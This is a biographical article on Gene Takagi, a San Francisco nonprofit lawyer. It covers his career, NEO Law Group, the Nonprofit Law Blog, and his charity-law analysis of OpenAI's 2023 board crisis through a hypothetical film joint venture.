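# Gene Takagi, San Francisco nonprofit lawyer, and his commentary on OpenAI

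## Education, early career and the law of charities

Gene Takagi is a San Francisco lawyer who advises nonprofits. He is a principal of NEO Law Group, a small firm that works only in this field, and he writes the Nonprofit Law Blog. He has represented over 800 nonprofits, according to *Gene Takagi*, a profile by BoardSource, an organization that supports nonprofit boards. Most are charities, typically small or medium-sized, with no lawyer on staff. In *Attorney For Nonprofits*, published on the blog, Takagi describes days spent reviewing bylaws, preparing tax-exemption applications and talking executives through compliance problems.

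OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is very different from those clients, but much of the law that binds a food bank also binds OpenAI's nonprofit board. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, still controls its for-profit company. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, most news stories left out nonprofit law. Takagi pointed this out in *Nonprofit Radio*, a Nonprofit Law Blog post that accompanied a podcast interview, and began explaining the law they had omitted.

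### Career before 2005

Takagi or his hosts wrote most of his published biographies, which share text. The career paragraph on him from Candid, an information service for nonprofits, matches the one in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Gene Takagi* nearly word for word, so their agreement confirms little. Avvo's *Gene Takagi*, a lawyer directory entry, is the closest to an independent record. Avvo combines what lawyers enter about themselves with data it collects from state bar associations, so its date for his law licence is more reliable than its dates for his degrees and jobs, which probably came from him.

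Takagi received his bachelor's degree from the University of British Columbia in 1994, according to Avvo. He told Innov8Social, a site about social enterprise, around 2013 that he had studied zoology and oceanography. He then worked in operations for a duty-free business in San Francisco, as a management consultant for the specialty retailer Allders International, and as managing director of Suki's International, a beauty and education company. According to Lawline's *Gene Takagi*, a biography from about 2008, he managed annual budgets of up to $50 million across his management jobs. None of these sources dates the jobs, and the duty-free business and Allders may be the same employer.

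Takagi gives the most weight to the time he laid off all his co-workers as operations manager at a large branch of a global retailer, which he does not name. He writes that the experience made him reject the maxim "work to live, don't live to work" and look for a job that expressed who he was.

Takagi earned a master's degree in nonprofit administration from the University of San Francisco, which Avvo dates to 1998. He also became director of the medical and behavior divisions of the San Francisco SPCA, an animal-welfare charity, where, he told Innov8Social, he learned the power of advocacy. He already had nonprofit work in mind when he entered the UCLA School of Law, and he graduated in 2001. Innov8Social's notes place the SPCA job between his master's studies and law school. But an American law degree normally takes three years, so on Avvo's dates he would have started at UCLA in 1998,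 the year Avvo gives for his master's. He most likely held the SPCA job while still studying for that degree.

Takagi was licensed in California in 2001, according to Avvo, and joined the corporate group of Sheppard, Mullin, Richter & Hampton, one of the hundred highest-earning law firms in the United States, where he stayed until 2004. His biographies mostly record work he did in those years outside the firm's ordinary business. He helped form the Museum of the African Diaspora in San Francisco, and in 2003 the mayor of Newark, California, commended him for his work with the city's chamber of commerce. That year the Bar Association of San Francisco also named him Outstanding Barrister of the Year ("barrister" is the association's word for its newer lawyers) and gave him an award for volunteer service.

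Takagi told Innov8Social that corporate and securities work at a big firm made him think again about nonprofit law. He opened his own practice on January 1, 2005. He still valued his years at the firm, and in the same interview he advised young lawyers to learn tax and corporate securities law before joining a firm dedicated to nonprofits. That makes sense because much of charity law is corporate law applied to organizations without shareholders.

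### A corporation without owners

In Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit and Exempt Organizations Law Practice*, Takagi describes the field as a blend of state law on nonprofit corporations, federal law on tax exemption and state law on charitable trusts. To see how these fit together, suppose some neighbors in Fresno repair old bicycles and give them to children whose families cannot afford one.

To set up a charity in California, the founders file articles of incorporation with the Secretary of State, which create the corporation and state its purpose. They then apply separately to the Internal Revenue Service for recognition as a 501(c)(3) organization, named for the section of the tax code that exempts nonprofits from federal income tax if they are organized and run for charitable or similar purposes. California courts read "charitable purpose" broadly, according to the California Department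 of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*. The term covers education, religion, health, relief of poverty and other purposes that benefit the community. The benefit has to reach a significant part of the community and not just particular people, so giving free bicycles to poor children would qualify, but giving them to the founders' own children would not.

The Department of Justice warns that directors may still have to account for charitable assets even if the corporation never obtains its tax exemption, so a failed application does not return the founders to running a private club.

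California calls its standard charitable corporation a "nonprofit public benefit corporation", but in the debate about OpenAI, "public benefit corporation" means a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' interests. Such a company can pay dividends to its owners.

The bicycle charity has no owners. It issues no shares, and California law forbids it to distribute profits, gains or dividends to any person. It can charge for repairs, pay a mechanic and end the year with a surplus, but it must use the money for its charitable work. Its founders can dissolve the corporation, but they cannot take back its assets, even tools they donated. The assets must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes.

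A charity's directors owe their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty, to the organization and its mission. In an ordinary company, by contrast, the shareholders elect the board, can sue it, and can agree to go into a different business. A director breaches the duty of loyalty by steering the charity's tire orders to a brother's overpriced shop, and the duty of care by never looking at the accounts. *What Every Nonprofit Board Member Should Know*, an outline from the San Francisco law firm Adler & Colvin, sets a fairly high standard. Directors should know the mission as the articles state it and have a working knowledge of the main tax rules and charitable trust law. They may rely on experts for the rest.

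Takagi has warned against overstating the contrast between charities and businesses. He told Innov8Social that it is a misconception that a company director's primary purpose is to maximize shareholder value, although he thought it unclear how far a company's board can go in promoting a social cause. Charities still differ because their boards have only a social purpose to serve, whereas a company's board may take one into account.

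### Charitable trusts and restricted gifts

Suppose that after ten years the Fresno board decides that cooking classes for adults would do more good than bicycles. It can amend the articles and start teaching, but it cannot simply spend the money meant for bicycles on the classes.

The reason is the charitable trust doctrine, under which property given for a charitable purpose must keep serving that purpose. California courts apply it to a charitable corporation's own assets, even without a separate trust. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine* explains that the purpose the charity had declared when it accepted a gift determines how the gift can be used. The rule applies even if the donor attached no conditions, and even if the charity later changes its purpose, transfers the assets or dissolves. So the Fresno charity could spend gifts that arrived before the amendment only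 on the original purpose, but could spend later gifts on cooking.

The doctrine may also apply to earned income, such as the fees from ten years of repairs. One reason is that it may be impossible to separate donations from other revenue. The other is that the charity may have earned those fees only because donations paid for the workshop.

Loose wording in a charity's articles does not always free its board to use the money for something else. The articles are the main evidence of purpose, but California courts have also considered informal and oral declarations, the organization's main activities, and what it told the tax authorities and the public. If the purpose in the Fresno articles was only to "help families", but every leaflet and tax return for ten years described bicycles for children, a court could well conclude that the money was for bicycles.

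When a charitable purpose becomes illegal, impossible or impracticable, the doctrine of *cy pres* (law French for "as near as possible") redirects the property to the nearest workable charitable purpose. A board's belief that it has found a better cause does not meet that test. The Nonprofit Law Blog refers readers to one critic of this strictness, Robert A. Katz, who argued in a 2005 law-review article that trust law should not curb a board's discretion over its mission and its unrestricted assets. Local directors may know what their town needs better than the people who wrote the charity's governing document years ago. But the donors gave to a bicycle charity, and most of them will never hear that its purpose has changed.

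A restricted gift is a donation that may be used only for the narrower purpose the donor specified. If a donor gives the Fresno charity $20,000 to design a bicycle that children with weak legs can pedal by hand, the board may not spend it on rent, although rent also serves the mission. Once the charity has used the money to make a design, the restriction applies to the design. In Nonprofit Law Blog's *An OpenAI-Inspired Nonprofit Law Story*, Takagi treats intellectual property made with restricted money as restricted in the same way, along with anything the charity later buys or makes with the proceeds of selling it.

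### Selling charitable property, or sharing it

A charity can still sell its property. If the buyer pays fair market value, the price that informed, independent parties would agree on, the cash takes the property's place. The charity's purpose therefore loses nothing, and the buyer can take the property free of the charitable trust.

Now a manufacturer sees the hand-pedaled bicycle and thinks an adult version would sell. It offers the charity $20,000 for the design, exactly what the design cost. That may be far too low. If an independent buyer would pay $300,000, a board that accepts $20,000 gives the manufacturer $280,000 in charitable property. Takagi makes the same point about cost in his story, and adds that a design's value depends on what its owner may do with it. A design that can only be used to make free bicycles for children is worth little to a manufacturer, but it might be worth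 a great deal without that restriction. The directors have to work out which restrictions really apply before they can set a price and negotiate at arm's length.

Alternatively, the charity could keep a share, for example by contributing the design to a new company while the manufacturer contributes the money for a factory. Takagi uses "nonprofit joint venture" for an entity in which a charity holds a mission-related ownership stake alongside other investors. The term does not cover shares that a charity buys only to earn a return on its savings.

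The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Joint Ventures* sets out the conditions for a charity that commits more than an insubstantial part of its resources to a joint venture. The venture must further the charitable purpose, and any benefit to private investors must be incidental. To be incidental, the private benefit must be small compared with the public benefit, and it must be indirect, unintentional, or necessary for the public to benefit at all. A manufacturer's profit on bicycles for disabled children might qualify if nobody would make them otherwise. A venture that neglected the children's bicycles to sell sports equipment to adults would have a hard time meeting the conditions.

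The more the charity puts into the venture, the more control it needs. If the Fresno charity keeps its workshop and contributes only the design, it must control the venture's charitable activities, and the manufacturer can run the rest. If it contributes everything it has, it should appoint a majority of the venture's board, or at least half with extra protections. These could include the power to choose and dismiss the chief executive, a right to dissolve the venture if the charity's tax exemption is in danger, and a clause that puts the charitable purpose ahead of profit. The test is control, so a charity can be in charge even with a small minority stake.

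The venture's legal form also affects the charity's taxes. Tax law generally treats the income of a limited liability company (LLC) as its owners' income. If the venture were an LLC and its adult sales had little to do with the mission, the charity could owe tax on its share of the income and might even risk its exemption. An ordinary corporation pays its own tax and can send the charity dividends, so it is safer for mixed activities. An LLC may be better for a venture that does only charitable work.

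### Who can enforce the rules

If the Fresno board does sell the design for $20,000, somebody has to object, and it is not obvious who. The charity has no shareholders who could sue. The children who would have received bicycles do not know that they missed out, and the donor usually kept no rights in the money.

*Government Code section 12598*, as reproduced by Public.Law, makes California's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purposes, sue over a breach, and suspend or revoke the charity's registration. A court can order the charity and the individual defendants to pay the state's legal costs. The attorney general also has regulations on the notice a charity must give of deals involving all or substantially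 all of its assets, which gives the office a chance to examine the largest transactions.

Courts can take away a charity's property. According to a 1953 opinion by Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court, a trial court found that the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society held its property for charitable purposes and had repudiated that trust. The trial court appointed the Historical Society of Southern California as trustee of everything the Pioneer Society possessed. The attorney general took part on behalf of the people of the state, and the Department of Justice still cites the case among the authorities for its oversight.

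Few others have the right to sue. The article *A Charitable Catch-22* lists those whom section 5142 of California's Corporations Code allows to sue over a breach of charitable trust: the corporation, or a member acting in its name; an officer; a director; a person with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets; and the attorney general. A reversionary interest is a right to get the property back if some condition fails. The attorney general can also authorize a private person, known as a relator, to sue. The donor of the $20,000 can therefore sue only if the gift agreement reserved a right of this kind or the attorney general authorizes the suit. A parent in Fresno who objects to the sale can do little more than write to the attorney general.

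Directors are the important exception, because they know what is going on. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), three trustees of a medical college sued the other twenty-three and the attorney general, alleging that the majority was acting against the charitable purposes for which the college held more than $1.5 million. The trial court dismissed the case, but the California Supreme Court reinstated it, so a minority of a board can sue without waiting for the state. For people who are not directors, much depends on the priorities of the attorney general's office, which had about 135,000 charities on its register when the Department of Justice published its guide.

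## NEO Law Group, the Nonprofit Law Blog and teaching

### The firm and its clients

Takagi dates NEO Law Group to January 2005, but the office did not have that name at first. Lawline's biography of him, from about 2008, lists "The Law Office of Gene Takagi", and around 2013 Innov8Social introduced him as managing attorney of NEO Law Group. The initials stand for "nonprofit and exempt organizations", his term for his field on the Nonprofit Law Blog.

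Takagi names Emily Chan as his first hire in *NEO Law Group*, a Nonprofit Law Blog post for the firm's twentieth anniversary. She was working with him by 2010 and later moved to Adler & Colvin. Michele Berger came in 2012 as a summer associate, while still a law student, and had become senior counsel by the anniversary. Erin Bradrick joined in 2013. She had clerked for a federal judge and worked as a litigator at the large firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Erin Bradrick has joined Gene Takagi as a Co-Principal*.

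Bradrick, the only fellow principal Takagi mentions, probably became co-principal between 2018 and 2021. The undated announcement of her promotion includes an award she won in 2018, and an earlier biography, Business Law Today's *Erin Bradrick*, lists her as senior counsel. By July 2021 Takagi was describing himself as "a Principal" and no longer as managing attorney.

The firm helps new charities incorporate and apply for tax exemption. It advises older ones on governance, mergers, joint ventures, fundraising rules, lobbying limits and closing down. Many clients also ask about fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity takes in a project without its own tax exemption, accepts donations for it and is responsible for how the money is spent. The notes to Nonprofit Counsel Podcast's *Legal Compliance for Nonprofits* (2023), an interview with Takagi, describe fiscal sponsorship as a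 possible lifeline that needs strong legal safeguards. Takagi also knew the sponsor's side from serving on the board of Community Initiatives, a charity that sponsors local projects.

Takagi has named a few clients. He worked with Kenji Taguma to turn the Nichi Bei Times, a for-profit community newspaper, into a nonprofit, and the Nichi Bei Foundation gave him an award in 2014. He also represented the independent board members of the Burning Man Project, the nonprofit that runs the festival in the Nevada desert. Independent directors have no personal stake in an organization's dealings, so they must make the decisions when their colleagues have a conflict of interest.

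Biographies of Takagi usually state how many nonprofits he has represented, and the figures are probably his own. The number was over 500 in a profile from about 2017 on ImpactSpace, a database of social ventures. It was over 700 in profiles from between 2018 and 2021 at the Nonprofit Quarterly, a magazine about the sector, and CompassPoint, which trains nonprofit leaders. By July 2021 it was "over 800" in the Nonprofit Law Blog's biography. The Skoll Foundation gives the same figure, as does BoardSource in a profile that was online in June 2026. Takagi has kept practicing since 2021, so "over 800" is probably an outdated minimum.

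### The Nonprofit Law Blog

Takagi started the blog in 2004, a few months before he opened his office. In the anniversary post, he reported over 2,000 posts (about two a week) and thousands of views each week. He calls the blog the firm's main way of sharing information accessibly. It also advertises the firm, whose logo appears at the top of every page.

The blog's main menu covers startups, fiscal sponsorship, boards, foundations, collaborations and social enterprise, and smaller categories range from employment law to dissolution. Takagi writes much of the blog himself. Bradrick has been a regular contributor, and Takagi's niece Hana Takagi has also written for it. He sometimes revises old posts, so a page first published in 2006 may include links he added in 2020.

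Each weekend, Takagi publishes *Nonprofit Resources of the Week* on Nonprofit Law Blog. According to its 2026 introduction, the list offers articles, tools and commentary on legal developments and trends in the sector, including equity, climate change and resilience. It was still running on November 21, 2026. Around 2013, he ran a similar series called "Nonprofit Tweets of the Week".

Each entry is a linked title with its author and outlet, and Takagi sometimes adds a short editor's note. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Resources of the Week* (August 2024) includes an Internal Revenue Service guide on scientific organizations, a New York Times article on homelessness, and a post about a study that found the 2017 tax law had cut charitable giving by $20 billion a year. In a note on an article by William Schambra, a conservative critic of large foundations, Takagi wrote that he disagreed with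 some of its generalizations but thought the issues worth considering. Including an item, such as those on AI he has listed since 2024, therefore does not show that he agrees with it.

Takagi also publishes his notes from conferences, such as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026). These take more care to read because he adds his own comments and links to the speakers' points. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from 3 Nonprofit Events* (2026) summarizes a talk about federal threats to nonprofits' funding and tax exemption by Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy at UCLA's law school. Takagi chose the links under her points, which lead to one of his own posts and to other lawyers' articles.

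### Advice on boards, charitable trusts and joint ventures

Takagi's posts on the law tend to start with a rule and end with something the client should put in writing. His advice on boards is less prescriptive, because the law gives boards a lot of discretion.

The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director* explains two sections of California's Corporations Code. The first lets a charity's board delegate management to a person, a committee or an outside company, as long as the board keeps ultimate direction. The second requires directors to act in good faith, in a way they believe to be in the corporation's best interests, and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. That care includes "reasonable inquiry", so a board that leaves the daily work to a chief executive has to keep asking questions about it.

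Takagi's practical advice on boards goes further than the statute. In the Nonprofit Law Blog's notes to a podcast on building a better board, he argues that directors must find out whether the programs do any good, as well as oversee the money. He warns against recruiting people by telling them "It's not that much work", and says candidates should hear about every expectation, including any donation the charity wants from them.

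Takagi thinks a board of fewer than five directors may be too small for most small, established charities, and that some directors may not be able to participate fully on a board of more than 20. He allows for many exceptions and thinks it usually matters more who the directors are. Nonprofits have traditionally discouraged direct contact between board and staff to keep directors from micromanaging, but Takagi thinks facilitated discussions between the two can make an organization healthier. He calls removing a director extremely difficult and contentious, and suggests it may be possible to find the person another role so that they can resign and feel good about the change.

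His post on charitable trusts is stricter. Besides the general doctrine, the Nonprofit Law Blog covers staff bonuses, which few boards would think of as a breach of trust. Suppose the Fresno bicycle charity has a good year and its board votes to give the mechanic an extra $5,000. The mechanic has already done the work for the agreed wage, so the charity owes nothing more. If it pays the bonus anyway, it may be giving away charitable money for a purpose other than bicycles.

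Takagi's solution is to mention the possibility of a bonus in the job offer, the employment contract or a written policy before the work begins. The employer can set the amount and the targets later. The possibility of a bonus may then count as part of what persuaded the mechanic to take the job, which would make the later payment part of the bargain and not a gift. This works only if the mechanic's total pay is reasonable. Takagi also tells charities to check their purpose statements for limits they no longer want, such as a restriction to a single city.

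The post also quotes a California statute that applies the doctrine to fundraising, so the wording of an appeal to donors can bind a charity too.

Takagi's 2006 introduction to joint ventures on the Nonprofit Law Blog explains why charities and companies form them. A charity may need capital or expertise, while a company may want the charity's intellectual property, a tax credit, or more political and community support. The two can also form a venture by accident. If the Fresno charity and a manufacturer start selling bicycles together and divide the profits, they may legally be partners, and each could be liable for what the other does in the partnership's name. Careful planning, usually with a separate legal entity, avoids this.

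In his later Nonprofit Law Blog post on the basics, published no later than August 2020, Takagi focuses on keeping the charity in control. One protection he suggests for a charity with only half the board seats is to require a majority of each side's directors to approve every decision. The charity can then block decisions but can't make the venture act, so power over the chief executive's job is probably worth more.

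In 2006 Takagi noted that ordinary corporations were unpopular for joint ventures because the government taxes their profit twice, once in the company and again when shareholders receive it. In the later post he nevertheless preferred them for ventures with mixed activities. He added that the venture could be a for-profit benefit corporation, which might help protect the mission, particularly when the owners sell, but he left the details for another post.

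### Teaching and public speaking

Takagi's biographies list him, without dates, as a former professor of nonprofit law at the University of San Francisco and a former assistant professor at Saint Mary's University of Minnesota. The Saint Mary's post appears in the July 2021 biography but not in the one from about 2017, so he may have held it between those years.

In 2019 Columbia University asked Takagi and Bradrick to develop a course for its master's program in nonprofit management. BoardSource describes it as an advanced course in nonprofit law, but Nonprofit Law Blog's *Business of Nonprofits* describes an elective that taught business and legal basics to managers, board members and consultants. The course had thirteen classes and a final exam. It covered contracts, employment, earned income, intellectual property and insurance. Four classes dealt with ways for organizations to work together,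 including parent companies with subsidiaries and joint ventures between charities and businesses. One required reading was about the National Geographic Society's venture with the media company 21st Century Fox. Takagi was still a part-time lecturer at Columbia in July 2021, but BoardSource's recent profile refers to his teaching there in the past tense.

He also gives guest lectures to law students. According to his notes on the Nonprofit Law Blog (2018), he asked a class at Chicago-Kent College of Law in 2018 to picture a street with a for-profit theater, restaurant, hospital, art gallery and law office on one side, and charities of the same kinds on the other. Since both sides offer the same services, the students cannot tell a charity from a business by its activity alone. He returned to the college to give the lecture *Social Impact Law* (Nonprofit Law Blog, 2026), which began with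 the different ways a lawyer can serve a nonprofit, from outside counsel to board member.

Takagi reaches a larger audience through Tony Martignetti Nonprofit Radio, a weekly podcast. He and Chan first appeared on it in 2010, its first year. He was still contributing in early 2025, when he said it had over 14,000 listeners a week. He is listed as "our legal contributor" in the notes to the show's *Lessons From The Sam Altman & OpenAI Headlines*.

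Takagi has written technical articles for other lawyers, including a 2008 explanation of group tax exemptions, with Barbara Rosen, in the journal *Taxation of Exempts*. Blue Avocado's *Posts by Gene Takagi* lists an article he and Chan wrote for nonprofit staff and boards on whether directors can vote by email. In 2011, long before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he and Chan wrote an opinion piece for the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* on the scandal at the Central Asia Institute, a charity founded by the author Greg Mortenson. According to his biographies, the *New York Times* and the *Nonprofit Quarterly* have also published his work.

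Takagi has also spoken to the officials who enforce charity law. In 2023 he used films to teach governance at the annual conference of state attorneys general's staff and charity regulators. The invitation followed his blog post on what nonprofits could learn from the television series *Ted Lasso* and *Succession*. He had spoken to these officials' associations before, since the biography from about 2017 lists them among his audiences.

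### Board seats and the 2016 award

Takagi's biographies were written in different years, so they often differ on which seats he currently holds. The dates below come from those biographies and his anniversary post of early 2025. BoardSource's more recent profile says only that he "has served" on these bodies, so it is unclear whether he is still on any of them.

| Organization | Takagi's role | Dates |
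|---|---|---|
| Net Impact | Board member | Ended by about 2008 |
| Community Initiatives | Board member | Serving in about 2008, ended by about 2017 |
| JCYC, a Bay Area youth organization | Board member | Serving in about 2008, ended by about 2017 |
| Independent Sector, a national association of nonprofits | Public policy committee | Joined 2015, ended by about 2017 |
| CompassPoint | Board member | Serving in about 2017, ended by July 2021 |
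| Nonprofit Quarterly | Board member | From 2018, still serving in early 2025 |
| BoardSource | Board member | Serving by July 2021 and in early 2025 |
| Center on philanthropy law at New York University | Advisory board | Three-year term from 2021 |
| Western Conference on Tax Exempt Organizations | Planning committee | Serving by July 2021, final year 2025 |

In 2016 the American Bar Association's Nonprofit Organizations Committee named Takagi Outstanding Nonprofit Lawyer. Chan had won the committee's young lawyer award in 2012, in her second year of practice, and Bradrick won it in 2018. The committee gives its awards every year, and in 2026 they went to an outside counsel, an in-house lawyer, an academic and a young lawyer, with another for lifetime achievement, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Outstanding Nonprofit Lawyer Award Recipients* (2026). Three awards are a lot for such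 a small firm. They come from lawyers in the same specialty, many of whom would know Takagi from conferences, so they are better evidence of his standing in the field than of his results for clients.

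## His analysis of OpenAI in late 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI was a charity, OpenAI, Inc., whose board also governed for-profit companies. Since 2019 the charity had raised money through these companies, whose investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap. On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Sam Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI's statement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the charity-law scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, recounts that almost all of the employees threatened to quit if he did not return. Late the following Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle to bring him back (PBS, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, 2023), and Fortune (2023) reported his formal reinstatement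 on November 29. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only member left from the old board.

Takagi's analysis is a two-part story on the Nonprofit Law Blog about an imaginary charity with a problem similar to OpenAI's. He published the first part on November 22, the day after OpenAI announced the agreement. He wrote that the events at OpenAI had inspired the story, but he did not match the characters to real people or tell OpenAI's board what it should have done.

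### A film about vaping

The charity in the story educates people about the dangers of vaping, and its board wants to make a documentary. A donor who recently lost a child to throat cancer gives $2 million on the condition that it pays for a film on those dangers. The charity hires a filmmaker and makes the documentary but still needs money for marketing and distribution. It creates a for-profit subsidiary, contributes the film to it, and sells equity to a few wealthy investors for $8 million. Takagi values the film at the $2 million it cost, so the charity has supplied 20% of the venture's $10 million.

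Some of the investors then persuade the filmmaker and the charity's founder to turn the documentary into a romance. The hero would be a likable e-cigarette executive who looks cool while vaping and falls for an anti-vaping advocate. The investors would accept an anti-vaping message with the end credits. They have lined up cameos by well-known actors and another $10 million in capital, raising the total to $20 million and cutting the charity's share to 10%. The charity's other directors are split, and the investors are threatening them.

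The charity had prepared for a conflict like this. The venture's documents contain four safeguards, and every investor saw them before buying in.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The charity's participation and investment must further its charitable purpose. | The charity could tie up its main asset in a business that does nothing for its mission. |
| The charity must be able to act exclusively for its charitable purpose, and benefit the other investors only incidentally. | Too much private benefit could cost the charity its tax exemption. |
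| The venture must not operate primarily to benefit its owners and investors. | Investors could argue that a for-profit company's first duty is to make them money. |
| The charity is the venture's manager and ultimate governing body. | The other owners could outvote a charity with a 10% share. |

Takagi notes that the law does not require all of these provisions. In the second part, he adds that the charity should have made sure nobody could change the documents without its approval. Otherwise the other owners might delete the safeguards.

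### Why the film stays bound to its purpose

In the second part of the story, on the Nonprofit Law Blog, Takagi argues that the venture can use the film only for the purpose the charity raised the money for. If the film belonged to an ordinary company, the owners could change the company's goals and make their romance. But the charity paid for the film with charitable money, so it held the film in charitable trust, and contributing it to a for-profit company did not end the trust. Only a payment of fair market value would have released the film from the trust, and in the story the venture did not make one.

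An investor might object that the venture did pay the charity in equity, since the charity put in a film valued at $2 million and ended up with a fifth of a $10 million company. Takagi does not discuss this objection, but his facts suggest two answers. The charity contributed the film when it created the subsidiary, before there were investors to bargain with over a price. The documents also limited the venture to the charitable purpose, so the investors bought into a company that could make a documentary and did not pay for the right to turn it into a romance.

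As directors of the charity, they must protect the property it contributed. Because the charity manages the venture, they must also advance the purposes stated in the venture's documents. These duties are easy to combine if the only stated purpose is the charity's own. If the purposes also include reaching the largest possible audience, the directors may have to choose between a faithful film and a popular one.

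### The board's options

Takagi gives the board three options, all of which depend on what the documents allow.

The board can insist on the documentary, even if that rules out a commercial film that uses the same footage. This is consistent with the restriction on the film, but the charity might lose the support of the other owners and the filmmaker. Takagi warns that the loss could damage the charity and its mission even if the documentary comes out.

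It can instead sell the charity's stake for fair market value. Besides a fixed payment, Takagi suggests asking for a share of the film's later earnings, a message about vaping with the end credits, and rights to some of the footage for a documentary to be released after the commercial film. The charity would presumably give up its role as manager and then have no say over a film that might make vaping look attractive, except for what it had secured in the contract.

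In the last option, the charity would give up management but remain an owner. It would still have to keep the restrictions on the film in place or receive fair market value for it. Takagi lists possible terms, including a separate documentary, the right to edit everything the commercial film says about e-cigarettes, and an anti-vaping campaign. The charity might also share in the profits. However, it would have to enforce a contract against people who had already tried to get around the last one, and it would own part of a film that might work against its mission.

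### What the charity should be paid

A sale is hard to price because nobody trades shares in the venture, so there is no market price. Like the design for the hand-pedaled bicycle, the film may also be worth much more without its restriction. If so, Takagi thinks the board should demand significantly more than $2 million.

The numbers in this example are invented, not Takagi's. Suppose the film is worth $2 million as a documentary and $12 million to a company that can use it however it likes, and the venture still has all $18 million of the investors' cash. While the venture can make only the documentary, it is worth $20 million and the charity's 10% is worth $2 million. If the charity releases the film for any use, the venture is worth $30 million and the charity's 10% is worth $3 million.

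A price of $3 million is 50% more than the film cost, but it gives the charity only $1 million of the $10 million that its consent added to the venture's value. The most the charity could ask is $12 million, which is $2 million for its stake and $10 million for the release. The investors would refuse that price because it would leave them no better off than with the documentary. The two sides would have to settle somewhere in between, and the charity would need its own valuation to know how much its consent was worth.

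The donor's restriction carries over to the proceeds, whatever the price, so Takagi concludes that the charity must eventually use them to produce a documentary on the dangers of vaping. The board can therefore let the investors have this film if it uses what they pay to make another.

He assumes that the donor set no narrower conditions. In the first part of the story, the donor asks only for "a film" on the dangers of vaping. Under that wording, a drama that took the dangers seriously might qualify, but the investors' romance almost certainly would not.

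### Nonprofit Radio and Wired

In December 2023, Takagi discussed OpenAI with Tony Martignetti in episode 670 of the podcast Nonprofit Radio. In the accompanying post on the Nonprofit Law Blog, he described the subject as the lessons of nonprofit collaborations "heavily influenced by money". They briefly discussed nonprofit joint ventures, and Takagi suspected that OpenAI's LLC was one.

He called this only a suspicion because he had not seen the LLC's private operating agreement. Without it, he wrote, it was difficult to say with certainty how legal compliance had led to some of the events.

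Takagi's reading list for listeners includes OpenAI's announcements, an article in the Atlantic by Derek Thompson, and "How to Stop Another OpenAI Meltdown", which Paresh Dave wrote for Wired. Takagi disclosed that he had given Dave "some very general background". That probably means he explained how charities and their subsidiaries work, so the Wired article isn't good evidence of his views on OpenAI.

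### How well the story fits OpenAI

The two organizations took outside money for similar reasons. When OpenAI announced its for-profit company in 2019, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power, staff and supercomputers. OpenAI's later *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* put the estimate at around $10 billion and said donations could not have covered the cost. OpenAI also said in 2019 that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance, so it was creating a hybrid. Takagi thought the result looked like something charity lawyers already had a name for.

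Later evidence supports him. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed in November 2024, answers "Yes" to the question of whether the charity took part in a joint venture or similar arrangement with a taxable entity. The question is broader than Takagi's definition, but the charity also reported that it controlled the for-profit companies and used them to pursue its mission.

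OpenAI's safeguards were close to those in the story. In the same return, OpenAI reported that it kept control of the for-profit companies and required their governing documents to put charitable purposes ahead of maximizing profits. Any contract with the charity had to be on arm's-length terms or terms more favorable to the charity. OpenAI had no written joint venture policy, although it had ticked "Yes" to the form's question about whether it followed one. Takagi's reading list includes a sample joint venture policy from Public Counsel, a nonprofit law firm.

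Parts of the operating agreement, which Takagi did not have, are now public. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes a passage under which the company's duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". According to Aprill and colleagues, the agreement also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's investors, like those in Takagi's story, therefore had notice that profit came second. But the safeguards in his story depend on who can amend the agreement, and neither passage shows who could amend OpenAI's.

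The charity's share was even smaller at OpenAI, about 2% according to 2023 reporting cited by Not For Private Gain. That figure is not really comparable with the film charity's 10%, because OpenAI's nonprofit was also entitled to all profits above the investors' and employees' caps. That right could have been worth a great deal or nothing, and the charity received no share of income in 2023. It was also uncertain who owned OpenAI when Takagi was writing. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast and career advice, that OpenAI's website had called Microsoft a minority owner until December 2023, when OpenAI changed it to say that Microsoft had only a right to profits.

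The film's donor has no obvious counterpart at OpenAI. At the end of 2023, OpenAI reported $21.1 million in net assets and listed none of it as restricted by donors. Earlier gifts could have been restricted, but the charity might already have spent them or turned them into research. Without a restricted gift, the argument has to rest on the charity's general purpose. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Aprill and colleagues write that Delaware courts treat a charity's general assets as devoted to its purposes. Takagi's basic point therefore probably holds for OpenAI, but without the extra protection that the donor's condition gives the film.

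OpenAI's charitable property is also much harder to identify than the $2 million film in Takagi's example, which was finished before the investors arrived. OpenAI told the tax authorities in 2016 that it intended to keep any intellectual property it developed, according to Thalia Beaty's 2024 report, reposted as *THE ULTIMATE OBJECTIVE IS TO MAKE AI SELF-AWARE & AUTONOMOUS*. It then contributed assets to the for-profit companies, which later released GPT-4 with investors' backing. GPT-4 may have depended on research that donors had paid for, but it would be harder to work out how much of its value came from that research than to value the film.

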